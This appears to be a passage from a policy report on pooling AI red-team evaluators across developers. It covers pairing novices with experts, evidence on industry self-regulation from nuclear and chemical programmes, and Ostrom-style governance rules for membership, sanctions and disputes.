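Grading the severity of a flaw is different because the expert and the beginner must agree on one answer. A confident but mistaken beginner can talk the expert out of the right grade, making the result worse than if the expert had worked alone.

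Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, measured when this happens in a simple visual task. Two people saw the same pair of brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person said which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. The researchers used many such trials to work out each person's sensitivity, *s*, which is higher for people who can detect fainter differences.

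The model that fitted the results best assumes that the partners tell each other how confident they are. As *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets it out, a person's confidence is the strength of the signal divided by the noise in that person's perception. When two people combine their confidence, their signals add up to *s*₁ + *s*₂. Their noise, which has size 1 for each of them on this scale, grows only to √2 because it is independent and partly cancels out. The pair's sensitivity is therefore:

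(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

If the stronger partner has a sensitivity of 1 and the weaker partner has a sensitivity of *s*₂, the pair does better than the stronger partner alone only when (1 + *s*₂)/√2 is greater than 1, which means *s*₂ must be greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A partner below that level makes the pair do worse because the pair treats "fairly sure" the same from both people, which gives too much weight to the person with noisier perception.

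Bahrami and colleagues compared this with a model in which partners share everything they perceived and how reliable it is. Under that model, the pair's sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), so even a very weak partner would help slightly.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity (stronger partner = 1) | Pair that shares confidence | Pair that shares all its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
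| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity did better than their stronger members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to some people's displays. Pairs still gained when both partners had the same amount of noise, but not when only one had noise. When the weaker partner's sensitivity was below 0.4 times the stronger one's, the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner alone. These results matched the confidence model and ruled out the one in which partners share everything.

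Two further experiments tested what pairs needed to benefit from working together. Pairs gained nothing when partners could tell each other only their answers, even though they learned after every trial who had been right. Partners who could talk still gained, even if they never learned the correct answer. This matters for severity grades, because nobody may ever find out whether a grade was right.

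The experiment tested perception, so 0.41 shouldn't be used as a cutoff for evaluators. Two graders can also reread a transcript together, whereas Bahrami's participants couldn't show each other what they had seen. Sharing the evidence might bring graders closer to the right-hand column of the table, but nobody appears to have tested this for safety findings.

Confidence is also a poor guide when people are confidently wrong. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises later studies by Koriat, which found that pairs in this situation still follow the more confident partner and do worse than one person would. However, *Does interaction matter?* reports that if two people answer separately and someone always picks the more confident answer, the result can beat both of them. Discussion may therefore be unnecessary as long as each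 person records how sure they are.

### What AI red teams have tried

Existing accounts of AI red-teaming compare experts with crowds but do not test whether experts make beginners better at it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Claude and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The red-teamers included hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and language models that attacked other models or themselves.

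The crowds tended to return to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, and may have left harder ones untested. Experts explored different risks in more detail. But the experts usually had more time and computing power, and some could use versions of the models without safety guardrails, so their skill may explain only part of the difference. A beginner with the same time and access might have done better than the crowds did.

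Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers ask how expertise is spread across a team and what blind spots the team may have, but they don't say what mix of expertise works best. To find out, a pool will have to borrow a method from other kinds of work and test it on its own staff.

### Pairing, debriefing and rotation

The administrator can first have every evaluator work alone on an old model whose flaws the pool has already documented. Each evaluator needs a separate score for each field, because an expert in biology may be a beginner at hacking. The administrator then pairs each beginner with a randomly chosen above-median evaluator in the same field. Random pairing spares beginners the embarrassment of asking for help. Both partners should test the same developer's model so they can discuss their work without revealing one member's secrets to another.

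During a search, the partners should spend the first two days of each week apart and keep a log of what they try. They then hold a debriefing, which the administrator puts in both calendars. Before it, each of them writes answers to a few questions, the first of which comes almost directly from the call centre's worksheet:

- Which attempt went worst this week, and how could you have done it better?
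- What did you expect the model to do that it didn't do?
- What happened when you tried your partner's suggestion from last week?

At the meeting, the partners swap answers, and each writes down one specific thing to try the following week. A free lunch is a sensible reward for finishing the worksheet. Lunch cost about $7 a person at the call centre, where the group that held meetings outperformed the group that competed for $50 prizes. Bonuses for joint findings would probably produce a burst of effort but little learning, and they might also encourage partners to report trivial flaws.

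Partners should work more separately when they grade severity. Each writes down a grade, a confidence level and the supporting evidence before seeing the other's. They then discuss only the findings they disagree on, with the transcripts in front of them. Every few months the administrator samples old findings that a senior panel has graded independently, and checks whether the pair's joint grades were closer to the panel's than the veteran's first grades were. If they weren't, the veteran's grade should stand and the beginner should grade only for practice.

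There is little evidence on how often to change partners. About half of the call centre's pairs stayed together for all four weeks and the rest changed weekly. Sandvik and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, though they could have missed one. Four weeks is a reasonable default because the meetings worked over that period, and a pair that stays together can follow up on last week's advice. Veterans should also spend some rounds with another veteran. The strong sales agents learned only from each other, so a veteran always paired with a beginner may not improve.

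### A trial on the pool's own staff

Suppose a pool has 24 beginners and at least 12 veterans. Within each field, the administrator randomly selects half the beginners for four weeks of debriefings with a veteran. The other 12 spend the same number of hours filling in the debriefing worksheet alone. Both groups have time to reflect on their mistakes, so any difference between them should come from the veterans.

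If preparing and holding a debriefing takes each veteran half a day a week, the 12 veterans will spend a total of 24 days on the trial, or nearly five expert-weeks. Whether the pool can spare that time depends on how much testing its members need during the trial. The administrator should also record any extra hours that veterans spend answering questions or checking false alarms, and add them to the total.

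All 24 beginners take a test before the trial, at the end of it and 12 weeks later. Each time, they work alone for two days on a model that is new to them and has documented flaws. A scorer who doesn't know which group each beginner was in grades the results. If the paired beginners still have an advantage after 12 weeks, it is probably due to teaching. If they do better only while a veteran is beside them, pressure or the joint task is the likelier explanation, and the pool shouldn't count them as more skilled.

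A trial this small can detect only a large effect. By the usual formula, two groups of 12 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 standard deviations, which would put the average taught beginner above about 87% of the untaught group. Adjusting for scores on the first test will make the comparison more precise. The pool can also repeat the trial with new recruits and combine the results, and with 36 people in each group it could detect a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. Beginners in the comparison group can have their debriefings with a veteran after the last test, which should make it easier to persuade them to take part.

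The two groups will probably talk, and advice that reaches the comparison group will make the teaching look less effective than it is. Sandvik and colleagues reduced this problem by giving everyone under the same manager the same treatment, but a small pool has too few teams to do that. The pool can at least ask people not to share their worksheets until after the last test.

Random pairing can also mislead in a small pool if everyone draws partners from the same list. Guryan and colleagues give the example of four people with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weakest can draw 2, 3 or 4, for an average of 3, while the strongest can draw 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2. Strong people therefore get slightly weaker partners on average, which can hide a real benefit from having a strong partner. In simulations with about 45 players to draw from, a standard test wrongly rejected random pairing more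 than 18% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Guryan and colleagues correct for this by controlling for the average ability of everyone a person could have drawn. A pool can avoid the problem by listing veterans and beginners separately and drawing each beginner's partner from the veterans.

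## Whether strong developers raise weaker ones

Better evaluators will make a weak developer safer only if it acts on what they find. Studies of other industries suggest that strong companies can help weaker ones improve, but the weaker ones need to see good practice up close and have staff who can copy it. They also need outside pressure if the improvement mainly benefits other people. The evidence comes from young Chinese firms, heart surgeons, nuclear plants and chemical manufacturers, since nobody appears to have run a comparable study of AI developers.

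### Monthly meetings of Chinese managers

The only randomised experiment of the four took place in Nanchang, a city of about five million people. Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, selected 2,820 firms that were at most three years old and interested in joining a business association. They put 1,500 of them into groups of about ten and told the other 1,320 there was no room. The groups met monthly for a year. Managers typically toured one member's firm, then spent hours discussing topics such as borrowing, hiring and suppliers. Attendance averaged 87%, probably helped by a government certificate for managers who came to at least 10 of the 12 meetings.

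By the end of the year the meetings had raised sales by 8.1% compared with the control group, and a year later the gain was 10.3%. Managers also reported better management practices. A survey of one worker at each of 739 firms found a similar improvement in how firms managed their staff, which suggests that practices had actually changed.

Firms benefited from strong peers. A firm whose group happened to contain firms 10% larger gained about 1% more in sales. Size is only a proxy for quality here, since larger firms may have had better managers or suppliers. But larger firms also gained more from the meetings than smaller ones did, and groups of small firms from one sector were the only type without generally positive results. The meetings therefore raised average performance but did not help the weakest firms catch up.

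Some of the gain came from new business relationships. Firms found 1.2 more trading partners in their regular group than in a one-off meeting with managers from other groups. Members of an AI pool are unlikely to become each other's suppliers, so they should expect a smaller gain.

Cai and Szeidl also tested whether managers share useful information with competitors. They told randomly chosen managers about a government grant for firms and, separately, about a high-yield savings product for the managers' own money. Among managers who hadn't been told, having an informed peer raised grant applications by 41 percentage points in groups with few competitors, but by only about 20 points in groups with more. For the savings product, the increase was about 35 points in both kinds of group.

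Managers seem to have withheld information about money that could strengthen a rival's business, but not about money that would only benefit the rival personally. Even so, a good deal of information reached competitors, and firms in the more competitive groups did not clearly gain less overall.

AI developers will probably be similarly selective about what they share. A developer loses little by telling a rival that a popular biology quiz omits an important step, but sharing a better defence against jailbreaks could help the rival win a bank as a customer.

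### Heart surgeons in northern New England

In 1987 hospitals in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed a consortium to improve heart surgery. They first collected data on 3,055 patients who had coronary bypass operations between July 1987 and April 1989. Of these, 4.3% died in hospital. Death rates differed among hospitals and among surgeons, and differences in how ill the patients were did not explain the variation.

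The consortium then showed surgeons their results, trained them in quality improvement methods and arranged visits to other hospitals. All 23 heart surgeons in the three states took part. Deaths had fallen significantly by July 1993.

Every surgeon in the region took part, so the programme had no control group, and better equipment or drugs might explain some of the fall in deaths. The programme also introduced its three measures together, so we can't tell whether the visits helped more than the data. It is still encouraging that surgeons with very different results were willing to compare them.

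### Nuclear operators reviewing each other

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, because they had realised that an accident at any plant would hurt all of them. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (a licensee is a company licensed to run a plant). Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* quotes the remark from Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO.

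INPO reviews plants using teams that include staff borrowed from other operators. Borrowed engineers can explain how their own plants handle a problem and take ideas home. INPO also rates the plants and shows the ratings to the operators' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its rating. The industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

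The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, backs up this peer pressure. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO twice passed its own assessments to the NRC, which could then inspect, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees based this on a detailed case study, which again had no control group because every American operator belongs to INPO. Operators had strong reasons to improve after Three Mile Island anyway. King and Lenox also point out that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, and that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. An engineer from one utility could help another without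 her employer losing many customers, which would be harder for AI developers.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt.

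Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. A company had to reduce waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

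King and Lenox compared members with non-members across about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same industry. Members were dirtier than otherwise similar companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in pace was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after the start. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up members' progress, rather than that it slowed them down.

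Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same period. Without the comparison, the association could easily have claimed credit for its members' share of that decline. An AI pool that publishes only its members' progress could likewise claim credit for improvements happening across the industry.

Responsible Care may, however, have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the program prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. Companies that join may differ from those that don't, so the study based its estimate on differences in membership linked to regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join. This method works only if that pressure had no other effect on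 accidents. When the study instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

Both results could be right. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its own workers, whereas people downwind bear much of the harm from routine emissions. Members may have followed the programme's advice where it saved them money and ignored it elsewhere.

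In 2005, the association made outside certification compulsory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certification may add little if the inspector mainly checks that a company has the right procedures, or the members may already have made the easier improvements.

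### What the better programmes had in common

| Programme | Comparable results | Visits | Pressure on laggards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese business meetings | None | Monthly tours | None | Sales up 8.1% against a control group |
| Heart surgery in New England | Death rates, allowing for patients' condition | Visits to other hospitals | No penalties in the design | Fewer deaths, but no control group |
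| INPO | Plant ratings | Reviews with borrowed staff | Chief executives, insurer and regulator | Judged successful, but no control group |
| Responsible Care to 1996 | Self-assessment | Not required | Informal only | Emissions fell no faster than at non-members |

Four programmes are too few to prove which feature mattered, but the three that seem to have worked all included visits. Visits also have an obvious advantage over a written code that requires thorough testing before release, because a visitor can see, for example, that the testing team gets the final model on Thursday for a launch on Monday.

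Comparable results help a company see that it is behind. If the surgeons' figures had not allowed for differences between patients, a surgeon with many deaths could have said that his patients were sicker. Likewise, if developers take different tests, one whose model fails can say that its rivals took an easier test.

Penalties seem to matter most when a company pays for an improvement and someone else benefits. The Chinese managers needed no penalties because they kept the extra profit, but a chemical company that cuts its emissions may bear the cost and gain nothing. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which summarises Andrew King's research, reports that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and check compliance impartially, often through third parties.

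A developer will probably welcome advice about fixing a flaw that leaks customers' data, because the fix is good for business. Delaying a release for a month because the model has a small chance of helping a terrorist is expensive, and it mostly benefits people outside the company. A pool can achieve a lot through advice alone when a safety measure also serves the developer's interests, but it will need sanctions when the measure mainly benefits others.

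### Whether the weak developer can use the help

Some companies can't do much with good advice. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal attributed this to a lack of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Doing its own research adds to that knowledge, which also helps the firm understand other people's research.

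The Nanchang firms fit this idea, since the larger ones gained more. King and Lenox cite an earlier study of 16 chemical plants that also fits. It found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme, and that information flowed more easily among the more advanced companies.

In the call centre, by contrast, the weakest sales agents improved most. An agent can try a good technique on the next call after hearing it, but a company that hears about a flaw in its model needs staff who can reproduce and fix it, and a manager who will hold the release until the fix works.

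Many companies that build on other developers' models lack expert red-teamers. Kennedy and colleagues note that most people who can do expert red-teaming at scale work for the AI labs. Application developers may be unable or unwilling to run advanced tests, so they trust that the underlying model is safe. If a pool sends such a company a 60-page report on a jailbreak, the company probably won't act on it. The pool would do better to lend it an evaluator for two weeks to reproduce the problem with the company's engineers and check the fix.

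A pool could therefore require each member to employ at least one person who can repeat a test and has the authority to get a flaw fixed. If a weaker member had no such person, strong members would spend weeks of their experts' time on it for very little benefit. The small developer in the earlier example, with its single evaluator, might narrowly qualify.

### The weakest link

Even if the help works, a strong developer needs a reason to give it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described one in 1983. He imagined an island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection equals the height of that stretch:

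protection = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, ..., *x*ₙ)

where each *x* is one person's wall. With walls of nine, eight and three feet, everyone has three feet of protection. The owner of the nine-foot wall gains nothing by raising it to ten, but she gains a foot of protection if she helps her neighbour raise the lowest wall to four.

AI accidents are a matter of chance, so every developer's risk matters, not only the weakest's. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year and a third has a 5% chance. If accidents happen independently, the chance of at least one is about 6.9%. If one of the safer developers halves its risk, the total falls to 6.4%. If the weak developer halves its risk, the total falls to 4.4%. A strong developer that fears an accident anywhere in the industry can therefore gain about five times as much from the weak developer halving its risk as from halving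 its own, though halving its own may be easier to arrange.

This reasoning applies only if one developer's accident hurts the others. An accident can hurt them directly, for instance if a model helps someone start an epidemic. It can also hurt them if the public and regulators can't tell careful developers from careless ones. If they can, a careful developer may even win customers after a rival's accident.

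Barnett and King measured how much chemical companies shared this risk by tracking the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 industrial accidents. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%. After the launch, the loss was negligible.

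The fall gives strong companies a reason to support a programme like this, and King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies and those most dependent on chemicals were more likely to belong. But the companies that stayed out also got much of the benefit. Barnett and King found that an accident did less damage to the rest of the industry if the company responsible belonged to Responsible Care. Whether the other companies belonged made no clear difference. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that firms can get many collective benefits of a trade association without joining.

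### When a strong member stays and when it leaves

A strong developer should stay in the pool if

Δ*p* × *L* + *d* > *F* + *T* + *R*

Here Δ*p* is how much the strong developer's membership reduces the yearly chance of a serious accident at another developer, and *L* is the loss it would suffer from such an accident. The tests and findings it gets from the pool are worth *d*. Its fee (*F*), the expert time it loses (*T*) and the advantage it gives to rivals (*R*) count against membership.

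Some invented figures show what the strong developer's decision depends on. Suppose it pays a $4 million annual fee and gives up 20 expert-weeks, each worth $100,000 to it. It loses another $6 million because of what its closer rivals learn. The pool's tests and findings are worth $3 million to it, and a serious accident at another developer would cost it $500 million.

| $ million a year | Weak developer's risk falls from 5% to 3% | Weak developer's risk falls from 5% to 4.5% |
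|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of an accident elsewhere | 10 | 2.5 |
| Tests and findings received | 3 | 3 |
| Fee | −4 | −4 |
| Lost expert time | −2 | −2 |
| Advantage to rivals | −6 | −6 |
| Net benefit | 1 | −6.5 |

The strong developer stays in the first case, where the weak one has people who can use the help, and leaves in the second, where the weak one has no such people. For the strong developer to break even, its membership must lower the risk by 1.8 percentage points.

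The strong developer may also leave when the pool is working well. Suppose the weak developer's risk falls to 3%, but would have fallen to 3.5% with only the other members' help. The strong developer's membership then reduces the risk by only half a percentage point, and its calculation is the same as in the second case. If there are several strong developers, each may hope that the others will do the teaching. A pool can discourage them from leaving by reserving some benefits for members, such as early access to findings and priority in booking evaluators, which raises *d*.

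The advantage to rivals is the largest cost in the example and perhaps the easiest to reduce. If focusing the pool on findings that don't help anyone win customers cuts *R* from $6 million to $2 million, the strong developer breaks even at a reduction of one percentage point. It is also likely to be more willing to share such findings, as the managers in Nanchang were with the savings product. But the pool may become too cautious and exclude the safeguards that a weak developer most needs.

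### Credit that a weak developer hasn't earned

Membership may make a weak developer look safer than it is, an effect King and Lenox call a smoke screen. Outsiders can learn something from differences in how companies respond to public pressure, but those differences are harder to see when all the companies adopt the same code. A careless company can also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it took care. The companies with the worst records have the most to gain from this, which could help explain why Responsible Care attracted relatively dirty ones. They may also have joined because they had the most to learn.

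An AI developer could join a shared pool, book only two expert-weeks of testing, ignore the report, and still announce that it belongs to the same safety pool as its most careful rival. Customers couldn't easily tell how the two differed.

The strong developer then loses some of the reputation it has paid for. The weak one may also take less care once the criticism stops. If the pool's help lowers the weak developer's accident risk by two percentage points but carelessness raises it by one, the strong developer's benefit in the example falls from $13 million to $8 million. Its costs are still $12 million, so it should leave the pool.

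The evidence from the chemical industry doesn't settle how serious this problem is. Investors no longer marked down the whole industry when a member had an accident. This trust seems unearned, since members' emissions were not falling any faster than other companies'. But if Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right that members had fewer accidents, investors had some reason to be reassured. Barnett and King suggest that members' greater openness may also have helped outsiders judge them.

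A pool can reduce the problem by publishing how many expert-weeks each member used and how many serious findings that member has left unfixed. A weak developer may refuse to join on those terms, but the pool loses little if that developer wanted the reputation of membership more than the help.

### How AI developers compare today

Some of the conditions that helped INPO also exist among AI developers. There are only a few frontier developers, so a strong one can see which others are behind, and its help can noticeably reduce the total risk. The largest also have enough skilled staff to use what they learn from each other. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI now see firsthand how the two companies work, although they are outsiders rather than a rival's engineers.

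Few evaluation results are comparable across developers. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both warned against exact comparisons. Without comparable results, a pool can't show a chief executive that the company has fallen behind, and an insurer has no rating on which to base a premium.

Weaker developers also face little pressure to improve. The White House Accord is only morally binding on its signatories, and no American regulator licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses nuclear plants. Developers also compete far more directly than nuclear operators did, so they have more to lose by helping a rival. In these respects, a pool formed today would resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

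It is less clear whether an accident at one AI developer would harm the others. Nobody appears to have repeated Barnett and King's study for AI accidents. Chemical companies shared little of the damage from one another's accidents until Bhopal, and AI developers may likewise underestimate the risk until a disaster happens. A strong developer that waits until then to join a pool would save some fees but lose the chance to help prevent the disaster.

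For now, strong developers have the most reason to join a pool whose weaker members can act on advice and whose early work has little commercial value to rivals. They could begin by having evaluators run the same few tests on every member's models, under the same conditions, and visit each member to see how it handles the results. After a year, they should compare the members' progress with that of developers outside the pool.

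## Setting the rules for membership and decisions

Members of a pool can ruin it without meaning to. One developer might book six expert-weeks in case it needs them, then cancel too late for anyone else to use them. Another might pay its fee late, and the rest would soon see little reason to behave better. Villages that share a pasture have faced similar problems for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) examined mountain meadows and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their users had made and enforced their own rules for at least a century, and the oldest system went back more than 1,000 years. Ostrom identified eight principles that helped explain their success. She called the list speculative and doubted that the users had found the best possible rules, but it covers most of what a pool's charter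 has to settle.

### Who may use the pool and what they owe

Ostrom's first principle is that everyone should know who may use the resource and what it consists of. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate their alpine pasture, forests and wasteland. Outsiders who bought land there got no right to the pasture, and the existing users decided whom to admit. Without such a limit, people who look after a resource can't expect to enjoy the results. Even a few users can overgraze a meadow, so a 1517 rule also barred villagers from sending more cows to the alpine pasture in summer than they could feed through the winter.

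A pool's charter should name the members, the evaluators and the number of expert-weeks each evaluator has promised. It must also specify whether a member can book evaluators for its subsidiaries or for start-ups it has invested in. Otherwise one large company could use its membership to book evaluators for a dozen others.

A pool can give different members different rights. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom distinguishes the rights to enter a property, harvest from it, manage it, exclude others, and sell or lease any of these rights. A developer on a trial membership might be allowed to read the pool's general findings but not to book evaluators, while a full member could do both and vote on rules and admissions. Many long-lasting systems for sharing resources never let users sell their rights. A pool can likewise forbid members from reselling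 expert-weeks, which stops the richest developer from buying up everyone's share before a launch.

The second principle is that rules should suit local conditions, and that people should contribute in proportion to what they take. Four neighboring Spanish irrigation systems have quite different rules. Alicante has had a dam since 1594, so farmers who buy an hour of water at the Sunday auction know roughly how much they will get. In the systems without storage, farmers take turns. In all four, those who receive the most water pay the most.

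Proportional shares can be too harsh when water is short. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes irrigation communities in Taos, New Mexico, where members normally get water in proportion to their land, which also determines how much upkeep they owe. In a drought, the communities change the rule so that everyone has enough to survive.

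A pool could follow both examples by charging members mainly for the expert-weeks they book and letting them cover part of the fee with their own evaluators' time. It could then guarantee every member a minimum number of expert-weeks during the busiest months.

### Who may change the rules

Under the third principle, most people affected by the rules can help change them. All of Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to discuss policy and elect officials. People who use the meadow every summer are likely to notice sooner than a distant official that a rule has stopped working.

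Ostrom distinguishes between day-to-day rules, the rules for changing them, and the rules about who has a say. In a pool, the notice period for a booking is a day-to-day rule. The charter also has to specify which committee can change it and who elects that committee. Members should be able to change the notice period easily, but changing the voting system should be difficult, because members can't plan if the basic terms keep changing.

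Suppose five members pay 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the fees. If votes are proportional to fees, the two largest members have 65% of the votes and can reserve the pool all autumn for their own launches. If each member has one vote, the three smallest can approve an expensive training programme although they pay only 35% of its cost. The charter can prevent both outcomes by requiring approval from a majority of members who together pay more than half the fees.

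| Members in favour | Share of fees | Votes by fee | One vote each | Both majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest | 65% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Three smallest | 35% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Largest and two smallest | 55% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| All except the largest | 60% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Seven of the ten possible groups of three members can pass a proposal under the double rule, and no single member can block one. But the two largest members can together block any proposal, and so can the three smallest, so more proposals will fail. Ostrom found that Swiss villages that required unanimity adapted more slowly to rising labour costs than villages with looser voting rules. A pool should keep the double majority for fees, admissions and the charter, and let a small committee settle scheduling rules. If the members can't agree on a new budget, last year's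 should continue, because otherwise either side could close the pool by voting no.

The double majority works less well if one member pays more than half the cost, because nothing can pass without that member's vote. In the earlier example of three developers, the large one pays four-sevenths, or about 57%. The charter could cap its voting weight at 40 points. The other two would then have about 43 of the 83 points that count, enough to outvote it.

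### Checking that members comply

The fourth principle is that the people who check compliance should be users themselves or answer to the users. Checking often takes little effort. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer waits nearby and sees at once if the current one runs over time. Törbel's official kept half the fines he collected from people who sent too many cows up to the pasture. A user who checks on others also learns whether they are following the rules, and so whether she would be foolish to keep following them herself.

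A developer will notice if a virologist it is expecting doesn't arrive, but it can't see whether a rival gave her the promised access or fixed the flaw she found. A pool therefore needs a compliance officer with confidential access to the records. Members should be able to dismiss the officer by a double majority, but no single member should have that power.

Cox and colleagues recommend checking the condition of the resource as well as the behaviour of its users. In a pool, the resource is the evaluators' time and skill, so the compliance officer should track their hours, unfinished reports and resignations.

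### Penalties that rise

Fines in Ostrom's cases were rarely more than a small fraction of what a cheat could gain, yet most people obeyed the rules. Ostrom explains this with "quasi-voluntary compliance", an idea from Margaret Levi's work on taxation. People choose to comply as long as they believe others do, and the risk of punishment helps sustain that belief. A farmer who steals water once in a desperate season may need only a reminder, and a heavy fine could make him resentful. Under the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, repeat offenders face harsher penalties, up to banishment.

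For late cancellations, a pool could use these steps:

1. After the first in a year, the compliance officer sends the member a warning.
2. After the second, the member pays for the unused expert-weeks and goes to the back of the queue for the next busy period.
3. After the third, it can't book evaluators for six months.
4. After another, the remaining members vote on whether to expel it.

Cash fines do little to deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so the later penalties reduce the time evaluators spend on the member's models. Copying a rival's confidential files, or lying to evaluators about which model they are testing, should lead straight to suspension. A suspended member should still receive warnings about dangerous flaws, because withholding them would endanger users who haven't broken any rules.

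Evaluators need penalties too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for them. An evaluator would get a deadline to correct minor problems and would have to redo unsupported analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its official status.

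### Settling disputes in days

Ostrom's sixth principle is that users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. In northern New Mexico, irrigation communities still share water under agreements that local courts reached more than 100 years ago. At Chilika Lake in India, fishing communities and newcomers had no effective way to settle who could use the water, and in 1999 the conflict ended in the shooting of four people.

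The most common dispute in a pool will probably be about access. For example, an evaluator might ask for a version of the model without its safety filters, and the developer might refuse. Kalkar and colleagues would require the developer to propose an alternative. If the two still disagreed, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. Disagreements about what the tests showed would go to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. If the developer never supplied the requested information, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer couldn't pass by withholding it.

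These procedures have to be fast. SecureBio had four days to test Astra, and an arbitration that took a month would have ended long after the release. The charter could give the administrator one working day to propose a solution and the arbitrator two more to decide. If that is still too slow, the evaluator should get the lost days back at the end of the assignment.

### Governments above and working groups below

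The seventh principle is that governments leave users free to make their own rules. In Dhulikhel, Nepal, the municipality banned all harvesting of forest products, although villagers had long collected fallen twigs and leaf litter. Compliance was poor and the forest came under heavy pressure. A pool's founders can't write a government's consent into their charter, but they can consult regulators before they begin and give the charter a quick procedure for amending the rules when the law changes.

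Under the eighth principle, which applies to larger systems, small groups manage their own affairs within bigger ones. Some alpine meadows were overgrazed because several villages used them without common rules. A pool's biology and security evaluators could each run their own calendar, while a joint committee decides what happens when a launch needs both groups in the same week. If an American pool and a European one draw on the same evaluators, they will also need common rules.

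### How well the principles have held up

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles. They took 77 cases from the detailed studies and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles were present. They left out anything a study didn't make clear, so the totals differ from row to row.

| Principle | Successful cases where present | Successful cases where absent |
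|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear limits of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Contributions match benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Someone monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
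| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap, quick dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Government accepts users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common when a given principle was present, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except layers of organisation. The differences were largest for contributions that match benefits, rules that suit local conditions, and accountable monitors. A pool's founders should probably spend more effort on these than on the exact scale of penalties.

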